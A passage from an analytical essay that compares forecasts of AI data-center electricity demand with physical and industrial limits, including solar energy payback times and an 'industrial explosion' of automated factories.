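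Money also limits the total. The IEA reports that capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise another 75 percent in 2026, to about $700 billion. Doubling every year after that would bring it to $11 trillion in 2030, close to a tenth of the world's economic output. Cheaper hardware could lower that sum, and AI revenue at the major model providers has grown fivefold in a year. But the IEA says data center investment already exceeds what companies can pay for themselves, so the pace depends on whether lenders and shareholders keep expecting a return.

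### What forecasters expect

Professional forecasts project growth far slower than a doubling every year. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), from Bloomberg's energy research arm, BloombergNEF, extends furthest into the future.

| Forecast | Data center electricity | Average power | Implied growth per year | Share of the growth in world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2030 | 950 TWh | 108 GW | 14 percent | 8 percent |
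| Gartner, 2030 | over 1,200 TWh | over 137 GW | 22 percent | 14 percent |
| BloombergNEF, 2035 | 2,354 TWh | 269 GW | 14 to 17 percent | 17 percent |

The last column assumes that world electricity use rises by 1,100 TWh a year through 2035, although the IEA forecasts that pace only to 2030. BloombergNEF's growth rate is a range because its starting point is unclear. Its forecast that demand will quadruple implies a present figure of about 590 TWh, which is well above the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025 and close to Gartner's forecast for 2026.

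The IEA expects data centers to use about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, and BloombergNEF expects 7 percent in 2035. BloombergNEF's forecast of 2,354 TWh is 7 percent of about 33,600 TWh, which is the world total that the IEA expects in 2030, as Down To Earth reports. If world use kept rising by 1,100 TWh a year after 2030, 2,354 TWh would be 6 percent of the 2035 total.

All three forecasts depend on how quickly suppliers clear the present bottlenecks. The IEA projects that the electricity use of AI-focused data centers will triple between 2025 and 2030, growing 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate. Among its reasons are a shortage of memory chips for AI, which should last until at least the end of 2027, and a 70 percent rise in gas turbine orders in 2025, which means that developers who build their own plants to avoid waiting for the grid may have to wait for turbines instead.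 The IEA expects on-site gas plants to power only 15 to 27 GW of data centers by 2030. It considers faster growth less likely in the near term because of these shortages, and more likely after 2030, once investment has relieved them.

BloombergNEF pays more attention to grid connections. Governments and utilities have begun to change how they handle applications, but it finds most of the new policies too recent to show whether they speed up connections. Requiring developers to risk their own money has the best record. When Ohio Power introduced such a tariff, its pipeline of proposed data centers shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. This leaves fewer speculative projects in the queue, but it doesn't build any power lines. The United States has never connected more than 7.1 GW of data center capacity in one year, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power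 forecast to 194GW* (2026). Connecting that much every year would leave the country 19 GW short of BloombergNEF's base case in 2035, even with on-site gas.

If AI's average power kept doubling every year from 28 GW in 2026, it would reach about 450 GW in 2030, more than three times Gartner's total for all data centers. Epoch AI's white paper called over 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030, but the chips sold by the end of 2025 already needed about 30 GW, so reaching 100 GW would take growth of only 27 percent a year. The forecasters may be too cautious, as Epoch AI was in 2024, but their forecasts would have to be far too low for the fast column of the first table to hold even to the end of the decade.

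### Nachtrieb and Smith's 67 years

Nachtrieb and Smith apply the growth formula to the highest tiers, dividing the logarithm of each limit's ratio to present use by the growth rate. The logarithm is 9.1 for incoming sunlight and 10 for the Kelvin limit on waste heat. At 15 percent growth a year, use would reach the sunlight limit in 61 years and the heat limit in 67.

Nachtrieb and Smith apply that data-center growth rate to nearly all human energy use, which is 633 EJ a year, or 20 TW. This would add about 100 EJ in the first year, roughly the world's current annual electricity consumption. World energy demand actually rose 1.3 percent in 2025, according to OGN News' *Solar leads global energy demand growth in 2025, followed by gas*, and Nachtrieb and Smith's own average for 1964 to 2024 is 2.1 percent a year. At 2.1 percent, energy use would take more than 420 years to equal incoming sunlight.

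Starting from the 55 GW that data centers drew in 2025 pushes every date back by 39 years:

| Level of power use | Years from 20 TW | Years from 55 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 TW, enough heat to warm the planet by about 2 °C | 27 | 67 |
| 173,000 TW, all incoming sunlight | 61 | 100 |
| 430,000 TW, their waste-heat limit | 67 | 106 |

The rest of the world's energy use hardly changes the right-hand column, because at 2 percent growth it would reach only about 76 TW in 67 years.

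By coincidence, 67 years is the right answer to a different question: how long data centers would take to release 1,200 TW of heat. A hundred years of 15 percent growth is still a short time to use up a planet's sunlight. The starting point changes the dates but doesn't affect Nachtrieb and Smith's main argument that steady exponential growth makes huge resources look small.

They also ran a simulation that avoids the mistake. In it, AI's demand grows 15 percent a year, everything else grows 2 percent, and solar panels cover the Earth by about 2100. That date is hard to reproduce from data centers' present use. If their use grew 15 percent a year from 55 GW in 2025, it would not equal all the sunlight that falls on land until about 2113. Nachtrieb and Smith's projection that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world by about 2050 has a similar problem. It holds if other electricity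 use stays flat, but if that use grows 3 percent a year, the date moves to the late 2050s.

Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's growth earlier, but their dates don't account for them because they hold growth rates constant. Electricity could become too expensive, but power costs little next to chips, so the price would have to rise a lot. Companies could shift from training models to running them, which takes less energy per task, but total energy use may not fall because people are giving AI systems longer and longer tasks. Developers could also run out of human-written text to train on, perhaps by 2032.

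### How quickly solar power could reproduce itself

Exponential growth in power also requires building power plants, and the fastest possible pace depends on their energy payback time, which is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. If all the panels' output goes into making more panels, their number can grow by at most a tenth per day, so it takes at least about seven days to double. In general, the doubling time is at least 0.69 times the payback time.

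Damon Binder, who estimated that panels on all the world's land could supply 6,000 TW, has calculated payback times for a future economy run by AI and robots. He started with US government tables for 2017 of what each industry buys from every other, which let him count the energy used to make the steel, machines and trucks behind each product. He then adjusted the tables for an economy in which robots and computers replace workers, factories run at emergency rates, and nobody builds offices or other facilities that exist only for human staff.

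With present production methods, electricity in a solar-powered economy would have a payback time of about 1.6 years, longer than any other industry in the comparison, and the whole economy could double every 17 months. An economy powered by fossil fuels could double about every seven months, but it would emit vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before the fuel ran out. Free energy would shorten that doubling time only to five or six months, because the supply of machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Cheaper energy is therefore necessary for very fast growth but far from sufficient.

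Binder also designed a solar power system to reproduce as quickly as possible, with every part as thin and light as physics seems to allow. The panel is his plastic film, at about 100 grams per square meter. At night, power comes from batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron. Aluminum lines carry the power 1,000 km. The system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days, of which the panels account for less than two. Most of the construction energy goes into the wiring, towers and batteries, so a system that used its power on the spot, in daylight only, would take under two days.

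The factories that make the parts also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they are always too new to have spread that energy over much output. Including this energy and the time materials spend in processing raises the doubling time of the 1,000 km system to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with delays of up to 12 days at each step of the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

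These results hold only under demanding conditions:

- Robots do the physical work day and night, and there are enough of them.
- Manufacturers can mass-produce two-layer perovskite cells, which have reached 28 percent efficiency in laboratories but which no company makes at anything like this scale.
- The batteries last a year on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. A simpler catalyst would waste a little more energy, so this condition matters less than the others.
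- The energy goes into building more of the system, which leaves none for running AI. Any power that AI takes slows the growth.
- No other industry is slower. Binder thinks mining and smelting could keep up but is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which need long supply chains.

The factory calculation is the weakest part. Binder had an AI model work out the lightest plant that could perform each step, and nobody has built most of those plants. Comparing them with real industries is somewhat reassuring. For most of the ten most important steps, existing US industries take 1 to 3.5 times as long as the modeled plants to use as much energy as it took to build them. Errors of that size would turn weeks into months, which is still far faster than any energy system has grown.

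### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar use "industrial explosion" to mean growth in which robot factories build more robot factories. They expect it to start after AI has automated most mental work, which AI learns more easily than physical work, and to go through three stages.

The first stage needs no new machines because AI systems would direct human workers through phones or headsets. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three rough gains: about twofold from bringing ordinary workers close to the level of the best, threefold from running every firm as well as the top ones, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. They round the result to a tenfold rise in physical output.

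Robots then replace the manual workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that a fully automated industry using today's technology could double about once a year. The first starts from US manufacturers, which produced goods worth about half their physical capital in 2022 and so would take two years to produce as much as they own. Running around the clock under AI direction would roughly halve that time. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that works three shifts and is twice as productive as an average laborer earning $40,000, so it does $240,000 of work a year. The robot pays for itself in five months, but the cost of rushed factory construction lengthens this to about a year.

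Both calculations are crude, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. The one based on factories assumes that everything manufacturers make could become factory equipment, though much of it is food, medicine and clothing. The one based on wages assumes that a robot's work would stay as valuable as a person's is now, even once robots were plentiful. Binder's doubling times of seven and 17 months fall on either side of a year, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Binder was one of the people who suggested the factory method to Davidson and Hadshar, and both estimates rely on statistics from the same US agency.

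In the last stage, very small machines would build other small machines and could double their numbers in days or weeks. The evidence is that fruit flies can double theirs in days and rats in about six weeks, so something with a brain can reproduce that fast, although neither animal has to make computer chips.

The pace could also increase, because industries' costs fall as they produce more. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. The table shows how long solar power would take at these speeds to grow from its 2025 average of about 310 GW to 900 TW, the output of solar farms on a third of the land.

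| Pace | Doubling time | Years from 310 GW to 900 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Solar's growth in 2025 | 2.7 years | 31 |
| Binder, present methods and full automation | 17 months | 17 |
| Davidson and Hadshar, constant pace | 1 year | 12 |
| Davidson and Hadshar, accelerating | 1 year at first | 2 to 8 |
| Binder, minimal future design | 10 days to a month | 0.3 to 1 |

In the last row, at 40 watts per square meter, the final doubling would cover about 11 million km², an area larger than Canada, with plastic film in a month or less. Supplies of iodine and cesium would run short long before that unless designers had replaced them.

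### Reasons to expect slower growth

Payback times leave out most of the waiting in real construction. Binder accounts for delay by counting energy as more costly the earlier a builder has to spend it:

**growth rate × payback time × e^(growth rate × delay) = 1**

Binder's tables give the computing industry a payback time of ten days, which would allow its output to double in a week. A new chip factory now takes about two years to build. With that delay in the formula, output could double no faster than every five months, however little energy the factory took. For solar power with present methods, a two-year delay lengthens the minimum doubling time from about 13 months to 25 months. Robots would shorten construction, but Binder's very short doubling times depend on cutting it to days.

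Getting land and permits is harder to speed up with robots. A government can refuse permits for solar farms or data centers, and voters have already asked for this. Davidson and Hadshar accept that people may choose to go more slowly, but they expect strong pressure to move quickly, because a country that automated its industry first could gain a large economic and military lead.

The IEA forecasts that AI will have a far smaller effect on the wider economy. Using a task-by-task model of AI's potential productivity gains, it estimates that the resulting growth would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, or roughly 0.2 to 0.8 TW. That could exceed data centers' own use by then. The IEA also calculates that AI could save 13 EJ of energy a year (0.4 TW) by 2035 if companies used it widely to cut waste, so the net effect on energy demand could be close to zero.

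The IEA disagrees with Davidson and Hadshar mainly about whether AI will do physical work. The IEA expects the gains to come mostly in knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where extra output takes little energy. If that continues, faster growth will bring the world only slightly closer to the higher tiers. If robots can replace miners, welders and electricians, energy supply can grow along with the robots, and the history of energy use since 1964 becomes a poor guide to future growth. Both forecasts could be right for different decades, since the IEA's extends only to 2035.

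### Which limit applies when

Until about 2030, AI's power supply depends on individual sites and national grids. Forecast demand for that year is 3 to 4 percent of the world's electricity and at most a seventh of its growth, so a global shortage is unlikely to stop a project, but a missing substation in Virginia easily could.

In the 2030s, the yearly increase in the world's electricity becomes the more useful measure. If the total grows 3.6 percent a year and data centers' use grows 17 percent, data centers would take a third of the increase in 2035, when BloombergNEF puts their share of world electricity at 7 percent. They would take all of it once their share reached 21 percent (3.6 divided by 17), around 2046.

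Once data centers use all newly added electricity, AI's growth depends on how fast companies build power plants. The world's 3.3 TW of electricity and 20 TW of primary energy are therefore useful for comparing scale, but they aren't limits on AI.

Chips may stop getting more efficient before data centers draw 3.3 TW. If efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, it would reach the estimated limit of present chip technology at 16-bit precision by about 2040. If data centers' power use grows 17 percent a year, they would then be drawing around 0.6 TW, less than a fifth of the world's present electricity use. Until then, the two trends together would increase AI's computation by about 64 percent a year. Afterwards, computation could grow only as fast as its power supply, unless engineers developed a different kind of chip.

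The sunlight tier and its heat limits matter only if the rate of construction grows exponentially for a long time. Solar generation grew by 600 TWh in 2025, the largest increase for any generating technology in a single year, according to MQ World. At 29 percent growth a year, solar would supply as much as today's entire electricity system by the mid-2030s and reach 900 TW in the 2050s. But the IEA expects all renewables together to add about 1,000 TWh a year to 2030, and at that constant rate, reaching 900 TW would take nearly 8,000 years. A fully automated industry that doubled every year would reach it about a decade after the automation was complete.
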